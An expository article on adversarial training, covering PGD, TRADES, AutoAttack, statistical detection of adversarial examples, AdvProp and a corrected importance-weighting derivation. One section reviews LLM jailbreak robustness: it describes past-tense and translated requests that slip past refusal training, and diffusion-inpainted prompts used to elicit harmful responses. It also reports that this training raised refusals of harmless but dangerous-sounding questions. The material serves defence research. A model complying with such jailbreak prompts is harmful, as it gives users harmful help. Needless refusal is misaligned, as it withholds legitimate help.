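# Distribution mismatch and importance weighting in adversarial training

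## Adversarial training and importance weighting

Adversarial training teaches a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered the input to fool it. Importance weighting, an older tool from statistics, multiplies each data point's contribution to an average by a weight so that data from one population can stand in for data from another. Since about 2020, researchers have tried combining the two because ordinary adversarial training counts every training example equally, and a real attacker has no particular reason to treat inputs equally. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, so the examples here are mostly images.

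### Adversarial examples

A clean example is an unaltered input with its correct label. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The change must be limited in size, because otherwise replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog would count. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition. Suppose the model correctly assigns an input x to class c. For a chosen distance measure and limit ε (epsilon), an altered input z is an adversarial example for x if z is a valid input within distance ε of x and the model assigns it to any class other than c.

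The most common distance is the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind many of the results in this field, consists of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The customary limit is ε = 8/255, which allows every number to change by up to 8 in either direction at the same time. People usually don't notice such changes, but an attack within this limit makes an undefended network fail completely. An early version of the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network that gets 94.78% of clean test images right and 0.00% under the leaderboard's standard attack.

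### Projected gradient descent

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct label shrinks. The standard attack turns this around. It holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training method on the multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), whose update is

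x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)) )

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the projection. In order:

1. Start from the clean image plus random noise within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Throw away the gradient's size, keep its sign, and move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
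4. Project: move any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of its allowed range.
5. Repeat from the second step, a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps that each changed a pixel value by 2 levels, and they limited the total change to 8 levels. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, so it can range from 92 to 108. The random start moves it to 105, and the loss increases as the value rises. The first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It stays there unless the sign of the gradient flips.

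The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, so it needs less computation than PGD. But at large ε, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input within the limit, but when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for models trained their way, though later attacks found a few percent more failures.

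### The min-max objective

With an attack in hand, adversarial training is one formula:

min over θ of E_D [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change δ that hurts most. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that do well even so. E_D stands for the average over D, the distribution that the clean examples (x, y) come from. Nobody has D itself, only n training examples, so in practice the quantity to minimize is

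(1/n) · Σ L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i)

with each δ_i coming from PGD against the current parameters. The training loop takes a small batch of images, attacks every one of them, updates the parameters on the results and moves on. It has to attack each image afresh every time the image comes round, because the parameters have changed in the meantime.

The best δ depends on θ, so it isn't obvious that one may treat δ as fixed while updating θ. Danskin's theorem allows this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Ordinary networks satisfy neither condition, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy was 45.8%.

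The part of the formula that matters most for what follows is the 1/n. The inner maximum moves each image around inside its own small box. It does nothing to how often the image counts. An image that the network still classifies with 99% confidence after the attack gets a weight of 1/n, and so does an image that fell to the first PGD step. (The second image has a larger loss, so it already pulls harder on the parameters. But it pulls harder through its loss and not through its weight.)

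### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other widely used form of adversarial training. It first splits the robust error, the share of examples for which some input within the limit is misclassified, into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean examples. The other is the boundary error, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the model's predicted class changes.

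Lowering the error on clean data can raise the error under attack. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives a toy example in which the data lie on a line and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that makes no errors on clean data has a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within ε of a switch and an attacker can move it across. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets half the points wrong, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%.

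Their method, TRADES, puts the trade-off into the loss:

min over θ of E_D [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean input x, and x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second term penalizes any difference between the predictions on the clean and altered inputs, without using the true label. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the clean loss. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. In the same comparison, Zhang and colleagues list the network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.30% and 47.04%. TRADES changes the loss but keeps the same outer average, in which every example has equal weight.

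### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because nobody can search the whole box of allowed perturbations around an image. Any measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound that makes the model look more robust than it is.

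Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack to address this problem. It is an ensemble of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximize different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The drop was small for the model of Mądry and colleagues (47.04% to 44.04%) and for TRADES (56.43% to 53.08%). Other defences did much worse, including one network whose accuracy was 89.48% under the first PGD version and 0.00% under the second.

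The usual cause in such cases is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. For example, if a network's raw scores are large enough, its probability for the correct class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not change any of the network's decisions, but when Croce and Hein did this to one published model, a PGD attack that had been nearly useless began to work.

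Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the standard test for their leaderboard but also invited attacks tailored to particular defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard there. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at ε = 8/255 and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training.

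These scores also weight every test image equally, whether it is easy or hard to attack, so 75.28% applies to an attacker who does not select images by difficulty.

### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose the examples at hand come from a distribution p, and the average loss that matters is the one under a different distribution q. Write z for a labelled example. Then

E_q[loss] = Σ q(z) · loss(z) = Σ p(z) · (q(z)/p(z)) · loss(z) = E_p[(q/p) · loss]

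The middle step multiplies and divides by p(z). For continuous data, the sums become integrals. The ratio w(z) = q(z)/p(z) is the importance weight. The average of w(z) · loss(z) over a finite sample from p is an unbiased estimate of the loss under q. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) covers many uses of importance weighting, including the one relevant here, which is correcting for a difference between training data and test data.

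Dividing q by p only makes sense if q is zero wherever p is zero, a condition that *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) states explicitly. If the test data include a kind of example that never occurs in training, no weight can help, because there is no training example to weight. The weights must also average 1 under p, since the sum of p · (q/p) is the sum of q, which is 1. This average is a useful check, because weights that average something else are not a ratio of two probability distributions, though rescaling all of them by one constant doesn't change the best parameters.

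For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, while the two groups will be equally common at test time. The weight for A is then 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and the weight for B is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Over the training set, the weights average 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, as they should. If the model's average loss is 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B, the plain training average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, which looks fine. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 1.0 = 0.6, which is the loss on a half-and-half test set. Training on the plain average would therefore give far too little weight to the loss on group B.

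*Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier findings that importance weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance. In the example, 100 data points now account for half of the total weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. If B had made up 1% of the training data, its weight would have been 50 and the effective sample size about 40. The ratio can keep growing as p gets smaller, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly.

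Importance weighting also requires knowing q, or at least having a sample from it. In the two-group example, the test shares were given. Usually, people estimate the ratio from a small set of data drawn from q. Fang and colleagues show that even this is difficult for images, because estimating the weights well requires features from a well-trained classifier, and training that classifier well requires the weights. Their method alternates between estimating the weights and training the classifier.

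### Probability margin

Weighting examples differently in adversarial training requires a measure of how vulnerable each one is. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple measure called the probability margin, which is the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for a wrong class. The margin runs from -1 to 1 and is negative when the model misclassifies the example.

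Suppose a model classifies images as cat, dog or horse, and the picture is of a cat. On the clean image the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2. After an attack they are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, so the margin falls to 0.35 - 0.45 = -0.1 and the model predicts "dog". The margin is a difference between the model's output probabilities, not a distance in pixels.

An attacker who can compute margins can also search for images with small margins. Or the attacker might care about only one class, or submit a single successful image a thousand times. The attacked inputs then don't follow D, the clean distribution over which both the min-max objective and TRADES average. Zeng and colleagues proposed weighting the adversarial losses for this kind of reason. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) also proposes weights, but on the ground that a network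 has too little capacity to fit every adversarial example and should use it on those whose clean versions lie near the decision boundary. If q is the distribution of the examples an attacker uses, the identity above gives the right weights, but we can compute them only if we can write q down. This leaves open which distribution the average in adversarial training should represent.

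## How adversarial examples differ in distribution from clean data

Adversarial examples can differ in distribution from clean data in several senses, and importance weighting addresses only some of them.

### What "a different distribution" can mean

Distribution mismatch can mean that adversarial images differ statistically from clean ones. For example, running PGD on 1,000 clean photographs produces a second set with one altered version of each. Every photograph has the same weight in both sets, but the pixel values differ.

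Distribution mismatch can also arise when an attacker picks some examples more often than others, such as images that the model nearly misclassifies. The adversarial data then differs from the clean data in how often each original example appears.

Distribution mismatch can also mean that the attacks on a model after training differ from those used to train it. For example, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step adversarial examples had no robustness to PGD attacks.

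These claims often appear together, though each could be true without the others. Zeng and colleagues justify their weights mainly by pointing to an attacker who picks vulnerable examples. In the same passage, they add that adversarial examples at test time may differ from those generated during training, and that the clean distribution probably doesn't describe the adversarial risk.

Weighting works best for a selective attacker, who chooses which images to alter. If borderline images are five times as common in the attacks as in the data, multiplying their loss by 5 corrects the mismatch exactly, provided that training alters the images in the same way as the attacker.

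Weighting cannot correct the difference between altered and clean images, because a weight changes how much an image counts without changing the image. Adversarial training already addresses this difference by attacking every training image.

Importance weighting can't correct for an unfamiliar attack if the training set contains no examples of it, because there is nothing to weight. If the training set contains only a few examples, they need very large weights, which shrink the effective sample size, as in the earlier two-group example.

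### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Researchers published contradictory answers between 2017 and 2021 about whether adversarial images differ statistically from clean ones. Most of the argument was about the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, a two-sample method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

The MMD test needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A number called the bandwidth sets how quickly it falls. With x and x′ drawn independently from the clean distribution, and y and y′ from the other one, the squared discrepancy is

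MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity across sets. For example, if two clean images have an average similarity of 0.50, two adversarial images 0.52, and a mixed pair 0.49, then MMD² is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.04. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and MMD² would be 0. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

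With a finite number of images, the estimate is never exactly zero, so the test needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. The standard method is to shuffle:

1. Compute the MMD between the clean set and the suspect set.
2. Pool all the images and split them at random into two new sets.
3. Compute the MMD between the new sets.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times.
5. Conclude that the distributions differ if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

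This procedure raises a false alarm on about 5% of clean sets. Its detection rate, or power, is the share of adversarial sets for which it finds a difference. The result applies to the whole set and doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

### The dispute over detection

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues applied the test with a Gaussian kernel to handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), Android apps and medical measurements. They counted an attack as detected at a given set size only if all 200 repetitions of the test found a difference. For examples made with the fast gradient sign method, 50 inputs were enough on all three datasets. On MNIST, detecting an attack that changes about 20 pixels per image took 100 inputs. An attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel went undetected even with 500 inputs.

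Grosse and colleagues also gave a general argument that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the model would classify them correctly. The inference is flawed because a model with 95% accuracy misclassifies 5% of clean examples, and those come from the clean distribution by definition.

A large MMD doesn't mean that a set is adversarial, either. In their measurements, unaltered test digits had an MMD of 0.105 from the training digits. Mirroring the test digits raised this to 0.306, more than the 0.281 produced by the fast gradient sign method with a small perturbation limit.

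Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reran the test with a stronger attack, which uses optimization to find a small change that produces a chosen wrong class. The test found no difference with 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 it found none even with the entire 10,000-image test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification before they could detect adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimization-based attacks get past their approach.

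Carlini and Wagner also had reason to distrust MNIST, because another proposed detector relied on a real statistical difference between clean and adversarial digits that they traced to the border of the image. Border pixels in MNIST are almost always exactly 0, and attacks tend to make them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. They did not show that the border also explains the MMD results on MNIST, but it could well have contributed.

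Gao, Liu and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They first repeated the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and agreed that it fails. They attributed the failure to how people had been using the test, and made three changes.

The kernel came first. Distance in pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, so their kernel also compares the outputs of a late layer in a trained classifier. It has the form

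k(x, y) = [ (1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀ ] · g(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features, g is a Gaussian kernel on the raw images, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor g keeps the guarantee that the discrepancy is zero only for identical distributions.

Gao and colleagues then tuned the kernel, whose bandwidth earlier users had left at a default value. They chose the parameters that maximize MMD²/σ, where σ measures how much the estimate varies between samples, because this ratio determines the detection rate for large sets. They tuned the kernel on one part of the data and ran the test on the rest. Optimizing the bandwidth alone made even a plain Gaussian kernel on pixels detect adversarial data far more often.

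The last change replaces shuffling, which assumes that the images are independent of each other. An attacker who makes four adversarial images from one photograph breaks this assumption, and in that situation the ordinary test's false-alarm rate rose above 5%. Gao and colleagues instead used the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by random numbers that are correlated from one image to the next. This brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%.

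The revised test detected the difference for all six attacks and had the highest detection rate of the tests compared. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) later evaluated the revised test against PGD on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit. It detected 29% of sets of 10 adversarial images, 65% of sets of 30 and 83% of sets of 50.

Gao and colleagues found that the test still worked when they took the features from one network and the adversarial images from an attack on another. This matters because an attack that turns "cat" into "dog" has to change the features of the classifier it targets, so a difference in those features alone would be no surprise. They also tried an attacker who knows about the test and tries to fool the classifier while keeping the discrepancy small. The test still detected these images, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier,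 compared with 100% for an ordinary attack.

Zhou and colleagues think MMD is still the wrong statistic for small sets. It compares averages in the space that the kernel defines, but adversarial examples often differ from clean ones in how widely their features spread. A statistic that compares only the spread detected every set of 10 images in the same setting. It is easier to evade, though, and its detection rate for sets of 10 fell to 19% against an attack designed to evade it. Combining it with a second statistic, which measures how much an image's features change under random noise, kept the rate at 82%.

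Adversarial examples are harder to detect when they are mixed with clean images. On sets of 50 images, the 2021 test's detection rate fell from 83% to 34% when 40% of the images were clean, and to 5% when 80% were clean, which is no better than the false-alarm rate.

The statistical difference is real, and Carlini and Wagner failed to find it on CIFAR-10 more because of the test they used than because of the images. However, the difference isn't an argument for weighting. The main experiments started from test images that the network had classified correctly and did not otherwise favor any of them. The tests therefore detect the attack's changes to the images, and a model can learn about those changes only from altered images.

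### AdvProp

Training one network on both clean and adversarial images could cause problems if the two come from different distributions. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) traced part of the problem to one component of the network and fixed it there. They aimed to improve accuracy on clean images and used adversarial images only as extra training data.

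The component is batch normalization, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it computes both over the current small batch. This works well if everything in the batch comes from similar distributions. But if a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, its mean over a batch with equal numbers of each is 1. Subtracting that mean leaves the feature averaging −1 on clean images and 1 on adversarial ones, so neither group is centred.

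Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of batch-normalization layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. All other layers are shared. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the network with its auxiliary layers switched in.
2. Run the clean batch through the main layers and compute its loss.
3. Run the adversarial batch through the auxiliary layers and compute its loss.
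4. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

After training, the auxiliary layers are discarded and the network uses only the main ones. In the largest network in the main comparison, the auxiliary layers increased the parameter count by 0.5%.

Xie and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using two families of networks, ResNet and EfficientNet. They used a five-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

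| Network | Clean images only | Clean and adversarial, shared normalization | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

For the ResNets, mixing in adversarial images with shared normalization lowered accuracy by between 1.4 points (ResNet-200) and 3.2 points (ResNet-50). With separate normalization, it raised accuracy slightly.

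EfficientNet-B7 doesn't fit this pattern. Simple mixing improved it by 0.6 points, and AdvProp's separate normalization added only 0.1. For the smallest EfficientNet, AdvProp beat simple mixing by 0.9 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks learn features that suit both clean and adversarial images, so one set of normalization layers can handle both. They also point out that earlier work, which had always found a drop in accuracy, used weaker networks and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

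They measured the mismatch more directly by testing the trained networks on clean images, first with the main normalization layers and then with the auxiliary ones, keeping the rest of each network the same. The smallest EfficientNet scored 77.1% with the main layers and 73.7% with the auxiliary ones, a gap of 3.4 points. The gap for EfficientNet-B7 was 1.9 points, so the size of the mismatch depends on the network as well as on the images.

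The effect also occurs with ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating or shearing images. When Xie and colleagues gave augmented images a third set of layers, the accuracy of the smallest EfficientNet rose from 77.6% to 77.9%.

Loss weights would not have solved this problem, because the layer computes its mean and standard deviation during the forward pass, before the weights multiply the loss. A clean image with a weight of 10 contributes as much to the batch mean as an adversarial image with a weight of 1.

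### New prompts for language models

Language models provide the clearest recent case of unfamiliar attacks. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get an answer anyway. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an adversarially trained model may refuse a carefully optimized attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

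Their explanation uses the distinction between the distribution and the sample. Let q be the true distribution of prompts x and responses y, and let ℓ_rob be the loss after the worst allowed change to the prompt. The population robust risk is

R_pop(θ) = E_q [ ℓ_rob(x, y; θ) ]

Training can only minimize the average of ℓ_rob over a finite set of prompts. The inner search may fail to find the worst change to a given prompt, or the set of prompts may not cover q. Hu and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on the search and neglected coverage. For example, a past-tense request is ordinary language with a reasonable probability under q, but it is too far from any training prompt for the inner search to reach.

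Reweighting the existing prompts can't fix a mismatch like this, for the same reason that it can't add an attack type missing from the training set. If every training prompt is in the present tense, reweighting can't introduce another tense. Hu and colleagues therefore generate new prompts.

Hu and colleagues fix a harmful response y and draw prompts that would plausibly have led to it, from the conditional distribution q(x | y). An ordinary language model writes from left to right and gives the probability of a response after a prompt, but this method needs the reverse. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can take a response as given and fill in the prompt before it, which they call inpainting.

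A theorem connects the diffusion model to the population risk. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Let R_diff be the risk with prompts from the diffusion model in place of true ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the total variation distance between true and generated prompts is at most ε on average over harmful responses, then

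|R_pop(θ) − R_diff(θ)| ≤ 2Mε

If the loss is bounded by M, then for a single response, replacing one prompt distribution with another changes the average loss by at most 2M times the total variation distance between them. Averaging this bound over responses proves the result. For example, with M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

The theorem refers to the risk over all of q, but the proof averages only over harmful responses. Nobody knows ε, because measuring it would require the true distribution of prompts. The training procedure also takes its harmful responses from a fixed dataset and keeps only the generated prompts that work best, and the theorem accounts for neither of these departures from R_diff. The theorem is a reason to want a good generator, but the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

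For each harmful behaviour in their training data, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model and kept the 16 that drew out the most harmful answers, for a total of 1,600 prompts. They then ran adversarial training on these prompts, using an inner search that changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The training loss rewards refusals and penalizes the harmful response, and another term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original.

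They tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours with five attacks, and counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded. For Llama3-8B, the share of broken behaviours was 100% without adversarial training, 88% with embedding-based training on the original prompts, 77% with the best earlier method, and 36% with embedding-based training on the new prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the corresponding figures were 100%, 93%, 75% and 18%.

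Nearly all of these large improvements come from one attack. On Llama3-8B, training on the original prompts already held the other four attacks to success rates between 0% and 13%, and the new prompts changed those rates by only a few points in either direction. The inpainting attack's success rate fell from 88% to 32%. That attack generates its prompts with the same diffusion method as the new training data, so the comparison partly shows that a model does better when its training attacks resemble its test attacks. The tests did not include translation or past-tense rewriting, the two failures that motivated the work.

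Inpainting reasonably approximates attacks that don't depend on the details of one model. Prompts that Hu and colleagues generated with it against Llama3-8B worked on five other models much more often than prompts from the other attacks they compared.

Training on the new prompts alone was not enough. When Hu and colleagues left out the inner search, inpainting succeeded on only 23% of behaviours, but an attack that tries many randomly scrambled versions of a prompt succeeded on 88%. Training also made the models more reluctant to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. On a benchmark of such questions, Llama3-8B's score fell from 0.660 to 0.464, the same as with the original prompts. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 0.748 to 0.464, lower than the 0.544 it reached with the original prompts.

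Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%, but the choice of prompts mattered as much as the number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, and adjusted the comparison so that both models were equally willing to answer harmless questions. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the other. Even a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. Keeping 16 prompts and discarding 984 amounts to giving them weights of one and zero, so weighting made a large difference even though the main remedy was new data.

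## The importance-weighting argument and its assumptions

Most research on adversarial training assumes that the attacker is given a random image and must use it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this assumption in nearly every paper they surveyed on defences against small perturbations. Whether it is realistic depends on what the attacker wants. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to get that match past the copyright filter, but someone who wants to post an objectionable picture on a social network, and doesn't mind which, can choose the one the filter is most likely to miss.

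Zeng and colleagues designed their weights for an attacker who chooses which examples to attack. They posted the argument in 2020 and published it with the same derivation at the AI conference AAAI in 2021. The basic idea is sound, but the derivation needs correcting, and the weights depend on a guess about how attackers choose.

### From the target risk to the exponential weight

Let D′ be the distribution of the adversarial examples that an attacker actually uses. The defender wants a low average loss on those examples, so the target risk is

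R′(θ) = E_D′ [ L(θ, x′, y) ]

where x′ is an altered input. Ordinary adversarial training instead minimizes R̂(θ), the plain average over the altered training examples.

Zeng and colleagues point out that R̂ is often a biased estimate of R′. They object that it weights all examples equally, regardless of their distance from the decision boundary, and that it assumes an attacker with full access to the model will still attack all examples equally often. These two objections amount to one, because equal weights would be correct against an attacker who picks examples uniformly, however close some of them were to the boundary.

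To remove the bias, they define an importance weight for each training example:

s_i = D′(x′_i, y_i) / D(x_i, y_i)

Nobody knows D′, so they can't compute this ratio. They replace it with

s_i = exp( −α · margin(x′_i) )

where the margin is the probability margin on the altered input and α is a positive number that the experimenter sets. They wanted a small weight for examples that the model still classifies comfortably after the attack, a moderate weight for those it only just gets right, and a large weight for those it gets wrong. The exponential does this. Setting α to 0 makes every weight 1, which is ordinary adversarial training.

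The argument then concludes with two approximations:

(1/n) · Σ s_i · L(θ, x′_i, y_i) ≈ E_D [ s · L(θ, x′, y) ] ≈ E_D′ [ L(θ, x′, y) ]

The step from the sum to E_D only replaces a large sample with the distribution it came from. An appendix proves the related fact that small random batches give, on average, the same weighted loss as the full training set. The important step is from E_D to E_D′, which holds only if s is the right ratio. Zeng and colleagues assert that it is but don't prove it.

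Suppose three altered images have margins of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5, so the model gets two right and one wrong. With α = 2, their weights are exp(−1.6) = 0.20, exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and exp(1) = 2.72. The misclassified image has 73% of the total weight, the borderline one 22% and the safe one 5%. In ordinary adversarial training, each would have a third of the weight.

### The training algorithm

The weighted version replaces the loss with the product of weight and loss in two places in the usual training loop. At each PGD step, the algorithm computes the margin and the weight exp(−α · margin) for the current version of the image, then moves the image in the direction that increases the product. It then updates the network's parameters by gradient descent on the same product at the final altered images.

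On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used 10 steps of size 0.007 with a limit of 0.031, which is about 8/255. The weights require almost no computation, because the network has already produced the probabilities.

They also use the same weights in TRADES. The derivation fits less well there, because the TRADES penalty measures how much predictions change between clean and altered inputs. Weighting that penalty can't turn it into the loss under attack, even if the weights are exactly right.

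### A ratio taken at two different inputs

An ordinary importance weight, such as the one in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021), compares two distributions at the same point. Zeng and colleagues define a ratio with the altered image x′ in the numerator and the clean image x in the denominator, so the standard importance-weighting identity doesn't apply to it.

Using x′ in both places wouldn't help, because images with PGD noise almost never occur in clean data. D(x′) would therefore be close to zero, and the ratio would be enormous or undefined.

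The mixed ratio D′(x′)/D(x) gives the correct weight when there are finitely many images and no two have the same altered version, because D′(x′) is then the probability that the attacker picks x. With continuous inputs it gives the wrong weight, because the density at x′ also depends on how much the attack squeezes or stretches the space around x.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker picks inputs evenly too. The attack leaves inputs below 0.5 unchanged and squeezes those between 0.5 and 1 into the range from 0.5 to 0.75. The altered inputs are then twice as dense in the squeezed range, so the mixed ratio is 1 for the lower half of the inputs and 2 for the upper half. The correct weight is 1 everywhere, because the attacker picks inputs from both halves equally often. The mixed ratios also average 1.5 instead of 1.

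### The repaired derivation

The repair is to separate what the attacker picks from what the attacker does to it. Zeng and colleagues describe the attacker in just this way: someone who samples vulnerable data points more often and then crafts perturbations for them. Write p for the distribution of clean examples, q for the distribution from which the attacker picks clean examples, and T for the attack, which turns a clean input x into an altered input T(x). Then

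R′(θ) = Σ q(x, y) · L(θ, T(x), y)

= Σ p(x, y) · (q(x, y)/p(x, y)) · L(θ, T(x), y)

= E_p [ (q/p)(x, y) · L(θ, T(x), y) ]

Both densities in the ratio are now densities of clean examples, evaluated at the same point. The attack appears only inside the loss, so it doesn't matter whether T contracts the space or maps two images to the same point.

The weight therefore corrects for which examples the attacker picks, and the attack produces the altered inputs. As before, the attacker must pick only kinds of examples that occur in the clean data, and training must use the same T as the attacker. If either condition fails, the weighted average estimates the wrong risk even when q/p is exactly right.

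The ratio has to cover the label as well as the input. Importance weighting often assumes what *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* calls covariate shift, where the inputs have different distributions but the relation between input and label stays the same. An attacker who picks by margin breaks this assumption, because the margin depends on the correct label. If one person labels a blurry photograph "cat" and another labels it "dog", the two training examples have different margins, so the attacker prefers one of them.

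The repaired formula also gives the size of the bias in ordinary adversarial training. Since q/p averages 1 under p, the gap between the attacked risk and the unweighted one is

E_p [ (q/p) · L ] − E_p [ L ] = Cov_p ( q/p, L )

where L is the loss on the altered input and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So the bias doesn't come from non-uniform attacks as such. An attacker who concentrates on one class of images causes no bias if the model's loss on that class is average. An attacker who seeks out weak spots makes the covariance positive, and the ordinary average is then too optimistic.

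If the three-image example has only two classes, the margins determine the losses, which are 0.11, 0.60 and 1.39. Their plain average is 0.70. If an attacker picks the images 5%, 22% and 73% of the time, the average loss is 1.14.

### The attacker behind the exponential weight

With the repair, exp(−α · margin) is the correct weight, up to a constant, for an attacker who picks each example with probability proportional to its share of the data times exp(−α · margin). Zeng and colleagues evaluate against this attacker, setting the probability of attacking an example to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Training and testing therefore assume the same rule for choosing examples, though α can differ between them.

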